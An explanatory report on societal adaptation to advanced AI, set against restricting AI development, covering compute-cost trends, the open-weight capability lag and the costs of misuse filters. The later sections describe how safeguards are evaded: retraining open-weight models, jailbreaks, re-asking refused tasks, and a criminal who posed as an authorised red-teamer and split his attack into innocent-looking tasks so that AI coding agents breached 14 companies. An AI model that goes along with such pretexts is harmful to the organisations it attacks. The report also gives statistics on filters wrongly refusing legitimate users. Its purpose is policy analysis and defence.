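# Societal adaptation to advanced AI as a complement to restricting its development and spread

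## What adaptation means and where it acts

Societal adaptation to advanced AI is the practice of changing laws, institutions, infrastructure and habits so that a given AI capability does less harm once people have it. It complements restriction, a more familiar approach that covers any measure affecting which capabilities developers build, who gets them, or what a model will do for its users. A government restricts AI when it limits who may train the largest models, as does a company when it trains its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents. An example of adaptation is a bank learning to spot fraudulent transfers, whatever software the fraudster used.

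Most plans for reducing catastrophic risk from AI rely on restricting its development and spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (May 2024, revised January 2025), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves and two colleagues argue for taking adaptation just as seriously. They define adaptation as lowering the harm that society can expect "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability", where diffusion means how widely people have access to the capability. Adaptation therefore includes anything that reduces harm by changing something other than what the AI can do or how many people can use it.

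They give three reasons for not relying on restriction alone. Restrictions become less feasible over time, because smaller and smaller developers can afford to train a system with a given ability. Restrictions can also fail, since users find ways around a model's protections and some developers add none. And they block good uses along with bad ones, because the ability to find a hole in a bank's software is as useful to the bank's security team as to a thief.

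A safeguard is a protection that a developer puts on or around a model to prevent harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring how people use it. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains why safeguards work poorly on open-weight models. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot monitor them. The developer also cannot recall the model, because deleting it from a hosting site does not remove the copies people have already made. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and answers requests over the internet, so a fix reaches every user at once.

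### Five steps from a capability to its damage

Bernardi and colleagues divide the route to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. A threat model describes one such route, from a particular capability to a particular harm. Restriction acts on the first two steps by changing what exists or who can get it. Adaptation acts on the other three, through avoidance, defence and remedy respectively. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or costlier. Defence stops a harmful use from succeeding or weakens its effect. Remedy limits the damage once a harmful use has succeeded.

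Their example is spear phishing, which Bernardi also explains in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account of the argument. Ordinary phishing sends the same fraudulent message to thousands of people, hoping a few will hand over a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, with their boss's name and a plausible invoice, and the tailoring takes work. Suppose a developer trains a model that can do most of that work.

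A restriction at the development step would have to keep the model from acquiring the skill. This is conceivable for some dangers, because developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, doing so can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than protections added afterwards. But no separate body of text teaches phishing. A convincing fraudulent email is written like a convincing business email, so a model that can't write one will be poor at writing the other.

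The next stage is diffusion, where the developer decides who gets the model and on what terms. It can offer the model only through its own service, have it refuse requests that look like fraud, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. A refusal happens during use, but it still counts as restriction because it in effect gives the user a less capable system. These measures work only as long as the scammer can't find a comparable model elsewhere without the refusals.

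Now suppose he has found one. Avoidance means keeping him from using it. Lawmakers can ban this kind of fraud, police can enforce the ban visibly, and better tools for detecting misuse can raise his chance of getting caught. Legal deterrents are generally weaker against gangs that work from countries with no interest in prosecuting them. If he sends the emails anyway, the next step is defence. Mail providers can improve their spam filters, and public campaigns can make people more suspicious of urgent requests for transfers.

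In Bernardi's version, the initial harm is the theft of the victim's credentials. After that, only remedy is left, and he suggests insurance or compensation schemes that return some or all of the money. These schemes help the victim, but the thief keeps the money and the loss moves to an insurer, a bank or the taxpayer. Spreading the loss still helps, because a sum that would ruin one pensioner adds very little to each of a million insurance premiums. Freezing the transfer before the money left the bank would be more effective, because it would reduce the total loss.

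Whether a measure counts as a defence or a remedy depends on what the analyst picks as the initial harm. If the initial harm is a stolen password, a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, is a remedy because it limits what the thief can do with the password. If the initial harm is a stranger getting into the account, the same check is a defence. The label matters little, since Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as a brainstorming aid for going along the chain and asking what might break each link.

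Some rough arithmetic (not theirs) helps to see how the measures combine. Write a year's losses from phishing as

N × p × L,

where N is the number of attempts, p the share that succeed and L the average loss from a success. Avoidance lowers N, defence lowers p and remedy lowers L. Wider access to the model raises N. If attempts go up tenfold and nothing else changes, losses go up tenfold, and defenders would have to cut the success rate to a tenth of what it was merely to stand still. The three factors also affect one another, since filters that make the scam unprofitable will discourage some scammers from trying.

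Remedy also takes a different form when the loss isn't financial. For an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Both take effect after the attack, but somebody has to buy the generators and run the drills well before it. A remedy can therefore take as long to arrange as a defence, even though it comes last in the chain.

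### Resilience, and other people's use of the word

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient when it has a strong capacity to adapt, meaning that it can repeatedly anticipate risks, choose responses and carry them out. For example, a new spam filter is an adaptation, while the engineers, money and victim reports that let a mail provider rebuild the filter when scams change are part of resilience. Without enough of these resources, a provider may still have a filter, but it will become less effective as scams change.

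Other documents use these terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Adaptation is only the last of these, and means transforming a system so that future shocks do less damage. Screening orders for synthetic DNA comes under "resist" in that report, but the 2024 paper would class it as adaptation through avoidance. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) starts from an older definition of resilience, the ability of communities to cope with outside stresses and disturbances, and proposes ways to measure it, using causal chains like the ones above to decide what to measure. This report uses the 2024 paper's terms.

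Later work proposes adaptation mostly where controls on the model itself look weakest. *Small models, big threats* (2026) covers systems that need so little computing power that rules based on computing power will tend to miss them, and lists media literacy, AI education and incident reporting among the alternatives. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) covers abilities that come from outside the model, for instance when someone combines it with sensitive biological data, and recommends resilience against risks that other forms of governance can't capture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on whether such measures work in an AI context.

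### Climate, roads and cigarettes

The closest parallel is climate policy. Governments try to limit warming by cutting emissions. They also build flood defences, and farmers change their crops, to reduce the harm to people from the warming that still occurs. Bernardi and colleagues point out that adaptation is already a substantial part of the climate effort, citing an OECD figure of 27% of climate finance.

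The 27% covers only climate finance that developed countries provide or mobilise for developing ones, which totalled USD 89.6 billion in 2021. It excludes domestic spending, such as what the Netherlands spends on its own dykes. The adaptation share was 17% in 2016 and peaked at 34% in 2020, and the OECD warns that a few large projects can shift the split from one year to the next. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports that the share was back to about a quarter in 2023 and 2024. The OECD also complained that adaptation finance was persistently low in the same report that gave the 27%. That figure reflects what donors did, so it would be a mistake to read it as a target for AI.

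Comparable accounts for AI are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the known commitments, including a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in grants from the UK's AI Security Institute. It also lists a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, though AI resilience is only one of the causes it will fund. Overall, the report concludes that known spending on resilience is small compared with investment in AI.

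Unlike a storm surge, people who misuse AI can also adjust to the defences against them. A scammer tests the spam filter and changes his emails when they stop getting through. Adaptation to misuse therefore needs repeated revision in a way that a sea wall doesn't.

Road safety is a better fit in one respect, because the technology stayed in use and kept spreading while the harm came down. Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world’s safest roads* (2025) reports that between 1950 and 1966 the number of registered vehicles in Britain almost tripled and road deaths rose by just over half. Driving was getting safer per mile throughout this period, but deaths still rose because the spread of cars outweighed the improvement. In the terms used above, N rose faster than p fell. Deaths peaked in 1966 and then fell, to 1,602 in Great Britain in 2024, according to the Department for Transport's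 *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report*. The death rate per mile driven is now a twenty-second of what it was in 1950.

A long list of measures brought it down, few of them quick. A 30 mph limit in built-up areas came in 1934, and 20 mph zones around schools only in the late 1990s. Seat belts became compulsory in the front in 1983 and for everyone in the car in 1991. Drink-driving is the most instructive example. It had been illegal for years, but the law set no blood alcohol limit, and police struggled to prove in court that a driver was unfit. In 1967 Parliament set a limit and the police got breathalysers. Deaths in drink-driving incidents have since fallen by 82%, from 1,640 that year to about 300. Our World in Data adds that information campaigns on their own have mixed and often unimpressive results, and do better alongside strong enforcement. This is a reason to be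 cautious about the media-literacy programmes that appear on nearly every list of adaptations to AI.

Road safety also combines adaptation with restriction. A driving test is a restriction in the sense used here because it decides who may use a car at all.

The delay is even clearer with smoking. In 1948, 82% of men in Great Britain smoked in some form, according to *Smoking statistics* by ASH, a British anti-smoking charity. Our World in Data's *Once widespread, smoking is now uncommon in Great Britain* puts cigarette smoking at around 51% of men and 41% of women in 1974, and about 12% and 10% in 2023. The fall came partly from people quitting and partly from more people never starting. ASH's *Smoking Statistics Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) reports that the share of people who had never smoked rose from 46.7% in 2011 to 63.5% in 2024, a change that presumably has to wait for new generations.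 Bernardi and colleagues note that decades passed between wide understanding of the harm and the measures against it.

These histories are decent evidence that a society can reduce the harm from something without getting rid of it, but they are discouraging about how quickly it can do so. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI to be harder to adapt to than smoking or climate change, partly because the technology develops faster and partly because AI systems often cause harm more indirectly, so it may take longer even to agree on what is going wrong.

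### What the 2024 paper does not claim

Bernardi and colleagues support keeping restrictions. To avoid being misread on this point, they added a statement calling restrictions a crucially important part of managing the risk as the most advanced systems improve. They also say that adaptation is no more failsafe than restriction, and that developers should not treat successful adaptation as permission for risky releases. They object to the balance of effort between restriction and adaptation. They expect some adaptation to happen without planning, but not enough.

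Bernardi and colleagues don't rank their measures either. Besides infrastructure attacks, they discuss election manipulation and the loss of control to AI decision-makers, and for each they list a handful of avoidances, defences and remedies, from criminal law to rerunning a vote. They don't estimate what each measure would cost, how much harm it would prevent or how long it would take to implement, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a proper treatment would need vastly more detail. They do say that a comparison of measures should weigh cost-effectiveness and the effect on beneficial activity. For spear phishing, that would mean estimating how many password thefts a better filter prevents per pound spent and how many legitimate emails it blocks.

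## How long a restriction on a capability can last

How long a restriction can keep a capability in few hands depends partly on the cost of training a model that has it. That cost falls as chips do more calculation per dollar and researchers find training methods that need less calculation. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) analyzed how this affects the number of people who can build a given system. Bernardi and colleagues rely on that analysis when they argue that restrictions become less feasible with time.

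### Two effects of cheaper training

The calculation that goes into training a model is its compute. Suppose a developer spends i dollars on compute and gets a model with performance p, meaning something directly measurable, such as how well the model predicts the next word. Pilz and colleagues write

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h gives the compute that i dollars buy and f_a gives the performance that this much compute produces. Both improve over time. A developer who spends the same amount every year gets a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. A developer who is content with last year's performance can have it for less money, which they call the access effect.

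If a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and a hobbyist each have a fixed training budget, the company is the first to train a model with a new capability, such as finding flaws in software. As training costs fall over the following years, the firm becomes able to train such a model, and later the hobbyist does too. By then, the same fall in costs lets the company train a much better model, so it keeps its lead.

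The fall in training costs is easiest to check for image recognition. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips doubled their calculations per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. Better methods halved the compute needed for a standard level of accuracy every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement each year. Multiplying the two gives a 3.6-fold yearly fall in cost. Actual prices fell at close to that rate. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year.

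The early evidence for language models is more limited. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, cost at least $4.6 million in compute to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which, if true, means the cost fell by a factor of 3.2 per year. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, trained with more compute than GPT-3.

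For later models, the research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train, and its June 2023 version scores 122. Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from April 2024, scores 121 with roughly a ninth of GPT-4's compute. Gemma 2 9B, which Google released in June 2024, scores just under 120 with a fiftieth of GPT-4's. Counting from March 2023, these comparisons imply that the compute needed for a similar score fell about 8-fold and 20-fold a year, respectively, before any savings from cheaper chips.

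Two hand-picked pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI marks its compute figure for Mixtral as speculative. The figure for a small model also excludes the compute used for any larger model whose outputs it learned from. Other pairs imply an absurdly fast fall in the compute needed for a given score. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, slightly outscores Grok 4, released the previous July, with about 1/86 of its estimated compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall 3,000-fold in a year. It is more likely that the estimate for Grok 4 is wrong, or that its developer used far more compute than the score required.

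How long a restriction can last depends on how fast training costs fall, and that rate is very uncertain. If a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls g-fold each year, it reaches $1 million after ln(100)/ln(g) years and $10 million after half that time.

| Yearly fall in cost | Until it costs $10 million | Until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
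| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The 3-fold row is close to the GPT-3 history, and the 6-fold row is a little slower than the Mixtral comparison. The 60-fold row is well above both GPT-4 comparisons, so it is best read as a pessimistic case. The fastest rate cuts costs by twenty times as much each year as the slowest, but it shortens the wait by less than a factor of four. The budget of whoever the restriction is meant to stop matters about as much. At any of these rates, a restriction meant to stop an amateur with $1 million lasts twice as long as one meant to stop a criminal group with $10 million.

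These times cover only the compute for one successful training run. Failed runs, data and staff cost extra, and Pilz and colleagues note that large-scale training is a hard engineering problem that money for compute alone doesn't solve. An amateur starting from scratch would probably need longer than the table shows.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Two common claims about AI are compatible: that it is getting so cheap that anyone will be able to build it, and that only a handful of companies can afford to. The first is about matching an existing model, and the second is about building the best one. While the cost of matching GPT-3 fell, the cost of leading the field rose. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than twenty times what GPT-3 had cost three years earlier. Investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013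 and 2021, mostly at the companies already spending the most.

Leading developers have advantages besides money. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4. When a leading developer keeps a better training method secret, smaller ones get it only through leaks, departing employees or their own rediscovery. Some of the largest companies also design their own chips. These advantages make the access effect slower than in the simple model, where everyone benefits from each improvement at once.

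Leading developers can lose their advantage on tasks where extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better digit reader, and latecomers have caught up. Something similar can be true of misuse. A model good enough to break into a hospital's network stays just as dangerous when a far better model exists, unless the hospital uses the better one to defend itself.

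In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target applies to whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. A fixed-capability target applies to a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. She argues that a fixed capability gets harder to restrict every year because the cost of reaching it keeps falling, while the frontier stays roughly as hard to restrict as it was.

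Toner compares restrictions on AI capabilities with controls on nuclear weapons. Controls on uranium work reasonably well because a bomb takes a large amount of it, along with enrichment plants that are hard to hide. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would have to watch more and more people, until anyone with a big enough garden came under suspicion because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. Toner therefore rejects trying to contain dangerous capabilities indefinitely, though she welcomes delay as a chance to prepare.

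How long a restriction can last depends on what it targets. Requirements to test the largest new models for dangerous abilities and to report large training runs target the frontier, and they keep working as long as few developers train such models. Toner says export controls on chips may or may not target the frontier, depending on their purpose. They are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model may need. Purpose also matters for features built into chips to let outsiders check how their owners use them. She doubts these would stop terrorists but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

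A compute threshold that at first covers only frontier models can later miss models that are just as capable. In 2023, a rule covering models trained with at least as much compute as GPT-4 would have applied to few models outside the frontier. The same rule would miss Kimi K2.5, which by Epoch AI's estimates used a little over a quarter of that compute but scores 148, against 126 for the original GPT-4. Lowering the threshold to catch Kimi K2.5 would bring in many more developers, and the regulator would have to keep lowering it. Raising the threshold each year keeps the number of regulated developers small, but the rule then stops covering dangerous capabilities that were at the frontier in earlier years.

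Some dangerous abilities may first appear outside frontier general-purpose models. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Such specialised biological models could be useful for developing weapons, and limits on the largest training runs wouldn't apply to them.

Some argue that the frontier matters most even for misuse, because defenders with the best model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner accepts this argument in part. Pilz and colleagues think it works in cybersecurity, where a stronger model might find vulnerabilities before a weaker one does, but they are less hopeful about biology. A very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

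### Measuring the open-weight lag

The years in the table above assume that each person trains their own model. Most people never will. They only need one well-funded developer to match a capability and publish the weights, which tends to happen much sooner. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for noise, they recalculated the models' scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples.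 This test is lenient, because a model can pass it while probably still being a little worse. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. An earlier analysis by the same group found a lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The measured lag between open and closed models can depend heavily on which models are compared. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. That is higher than GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier, in August 2025, and scores 150.0. It is lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier, in November, and scores 153.5. The margins of error on all three scores overlap.

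Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public tests. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. The analysis acknowledges that its data are imperfect. Some private tests run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the gap at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across several fields.

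A lag in the relevant skill is more useful for judging a particular danger than a general average. Cyberattack is the only dangerous skill for which several groups have measured the lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts it at 4 to 7 months. The institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

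In one of two kinds of test, AISI's researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks ranged from what a technically minded non-specialist could do up to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

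The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, on which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack without help. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of what it is doing in a long task. The networks have no human defenders and few defensive tools, so the results don't show how open or closed models would do against a well-defended company. On the other hand, the researchers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which may do slightly better with more effort.

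AISI's comparison doesn't cover the biggest recent change, in April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill the institute had seen. AISI warned that its figure doesn't predict how fast open models would match them. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model could build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could. They work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor.

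Independent figures are in the same range. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3 on an index built only from cyber tests. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 tasks and the work of ten security professionals to estimate how long a task each model can handle, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus found that open-weight models lag closed ones by 5.7 months, and that the length of task the best models can handle has been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Together these findings would mean that the best open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

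AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months and Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months come from different tests and different models, so they do not show that the gap is widening. The fall in AISI's own estimate from 6 to 10 months to 4 to 7 months is better evidence of change because one institute did both sets of tests, but the later figure comes from two open models. The measured lag shortens as soon as a strong new open model is released, then grows until the next one. Not all open-weight developers keep up. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, released in July, significantly below the latest closed models.

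The tests may also partly measure a model's memory of the code rather than its skill at finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risks, planted flaws in well-known open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model remembered from training contributed to the answer. Such memory may be of little help with private software the model has never seen. Irregular had noticed the same thing in closed models, so it isn't clear which way this biases the measured lag.

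There is much less data on other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. There is no comparable figure here for biology, and AISI says its result doesn't carry over to other capabilities.

Even after someone publishes a model, a user needs machines that can run it. The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer, but renting the capacity is cheap. AISI estimates that one long run on the simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, against $85 for the comparable closed models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Once they do, restricting access to rented computers doesn't help much.

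### Safeguards on released or stolen weights

A short lag matters more because most safeguards don't last once a model's weights are released. As the previous section explained, filters and monitoring stay with the developer, and a user can retrain the model until it stops refusing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's researchers got past the refusals without retraining it, by asking again.

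This limits what tests of a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) can show. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards regardless of its score. A good jailbreak score for an open-weight model is therefore mostly evidence that the safeguards work in the versions companies run for their customers.

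Some developers put little effort into safeguards. Irregular's researchers gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios and it refused none of them, and Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past its safeguards in most of their tests. Bernardi and colleagues quote the French developer Mistral, which released some models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation. They expect these decisions to vary more as the number of developers grows. A country that requires safeguards also can't make other countries require them.

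Protections that remove knowledge from a model last longer than those that teach it to withhold that knowledge. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, or they can use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. Bernardi and colleagues list unlearning as harder to undo than ordinary refusal training, along with hidden fingerprints that help investigators trace a model. Fingerprints don't prevent misuse, though, and someone who has the omitted documents can try to train a model on them.

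Weights can also get out without the developer's consent. In 2023 Meta gave its Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and within a week somebody had put it online. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to try to steal the most capable models. A state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, so the capability reaches one more actor and the public lag doesn't change. A leak onto the internet has the same effect as an open release. In both cases the copied model runs without the filters on the developer's servers. Theft doesn't depend on training costs falling, so it can end a restriction within days of a model's completion, and nobody can forecast it by extending a trend.

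### Whether chips, secrecy and closed releases can slow the spread

The best argument that restrictions can last longer is that frontier training needs enormous numbers of chips, and governments can control who buys them. A rival without the chips can't lead, and may fall further behind as leaders spend more. Epoch AI's estimates provide some support for this. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba each trained open-weight models in 2025 or early 2026 with 4 to 6 × 10^24 calculations, roughly a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. One would expect such a gap if chips were scarce for these companies.

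But they stayed within months of the frontier with a tenth of the compute. Chip controls would have to cut their compute much further to keep a fixed capability out of their reach, and better training methods would undo part of that cut each year. As Toner says, the controls look more useful for slowing rivals at the frontier.

A shortage of chips could still limit how much harm people do with a model they already have, because every running copy needs hardware and models get better results with more computation per task. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex went from handling three-hour tasks to handling ones of more than ten hours when the researchers let it process five times as much text. A shortage would constrain a criminal who wants thousands of copies working around the clock but not, at AISI's prices, a small group planning one attack.

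Secrecy can also preserve a lead, and leading developers already keep their training methods secret. But they can't sell access to their models without revealing the models' answers, and a rival can train on those answers, a practice called distillation. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes an April 2026 White House memorandum that accuses foreign developers of doing this covertly. It says the resulting models seem comparable "on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost" but don't fully match the originals. Lebovic thinks this was true until recently but no longer always holds, and gives the cyber skills of an earlier GLM model as a counterexample. Closing accounts that harvest answers could lengthen the lag if followers rely heavily on distillation to keep up, but it is hard to tell from outside how much they do.

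The remaining possibility is that followers stop publishing weights, which some already hesitate to do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through their developers' services, although both companies have published the weights of other models. More developers may come to fear misuse or want to charge for access.

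A restriction on a capability fails if even one developer releases the weights of a model that has it. Suppose each developer able to train such a model has a 95% chance of keeping the weights private for a year, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that all do so is 86%. With 29, the number of organisations that had passed GPT-3's training compute by 2024, it is 23%. Voluntary restraint therefore becomes less likely to hold as the access effect adds developers, even if each is as careful as the first three.

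Real developers don't decide independently, which leaves more room for restriction than the arithmetic implies. They watch one another, and those in the same country answer to the same government. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk and reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones. Extending it to open models would have a limited effect on the lag, because most of the strongest ones come from China. A Chinese rule against publishing the weights of models with strong cyber skills would probably lengthen the lag more than any American rule, but it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

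## What restrictions cost legitimate users

While a restriction holds, it keeps the capability from both people who would misuse it and people who would use it well. Bernardi and colleagues call this the use-misuse tradeoff. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposed a way to weigh the two effects: a restriction is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it blocks plus the cost of enforcing it.

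Let H be the total harm from misuse of a capability and B the total benefit from its legitimate use. If a restriction removes a fraction m of the harm and a fraction u of the benefit, and costs C to enforce, it passes the test when

mH > uB + C.

Anderljung and Hazell leave C out of their formula and multiply two ratios. The value ratio, H/B, compares the harm and the benefit at stake. The targetedness ratio, m/u, compares how much of each the restriction removes. Their verbal definition inverts this second ratio, but their equation uses m/u. If enforcement takes few resources, the restriction is worthwhile when the product is greater than 1.

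How well targeted a restriction is depends partly on how often it affects misuse rather than legitimate use, and partly on how much it takes away when it applies. A user whose request goes to a slightly weaker model loses less than one who gets a refusal. Rerouting can therefore be better targeted than refusing, as long as the weaker model lacks the dangerous capability.

Restrictions tend to be badly targeted because they act early. A developer who sees a question about the best way to hack a network can't tell whether a thief or the network's owner is asking, but an investigator can find out later. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer measures that act later. They think restriction makes most sense where later measures work poorly, where the harm is very large, or where the restriction barely affects legitimate use. They add that preventing misuse can also make a technology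 more useful to legitimate users. According to an estimate they cite, people would get 300 times as much spam if companies hadn't invested in stopping it, and email would be much less useful.

Adaptation reduces the harm that restrictions are meant to prevent. A hospital that can restore its records overnight loses less from a cyberattack, so a restriction that once justified the burden it places on legitimate users may no longer do so.

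### Rare misuse and frequent errors

When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter blocks more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,900. It then blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so over 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

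The filter makes about 105 wrong refusals for each malicious request it stops. If each wrong refusal takes up ten minutes of somebody's time, that adds up to about 17 hours of lost work. This is very little to lose for stopping a step towards an engineered virus, but a lot for stopping a clumsy phishing email.

The example gives the attacker only one try. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 14 different wordings has a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Anderljung and Hazell suggest watching a user's behaviour over many requests, which helps a lot if errors fall evenly across users. In that case, an ordinary user who sends ten requests has roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of having three or more blocked, and the attacker would almost certainly have that many blocked. But real errors affect some users more than others. A virologist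 may have half her requests blocked while a novelist has none, and a count of blocked requests would make the virologist look like an attacker.

### A criminal who said he was a tester

Filters can also miss nearly all misuse, as a case reported in June 2026 shows. A low-skilled attacker broke into a server and ran AI agents on it to attack other companies. The server's owner copied the attacker's files and passed them to researchers at OALABS. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that they found over 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, documenting break-ins at 14 or more companies. The attacker often gave instructions as vague as "recon this", and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. He usually claimed to be doing security research or an authorised red-team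 exercise, in which a company pays people to attack it.

Codex flagged one policy violation in all those sessions, and Claude flagged nine. Most of these flags came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which a paid tester would have no reason to ask. He usually got past them by rewording his requests. The logs don't show that he made any money.

According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the researchers ran into several policy violations when they used Claude to build a tool for reading the logs. The safeguards hindered their investigation but barely slowed the man they were investigating. The report says the models he used were at least a generation behind the frontier, so newer ones may do better. His Claude installation was also stolen and still held some of its previous owner's sessions, so fewer than 1,000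 of the sessions may have been criminal.

Criminals had used this trick before. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* describes a case in which hackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and split their attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

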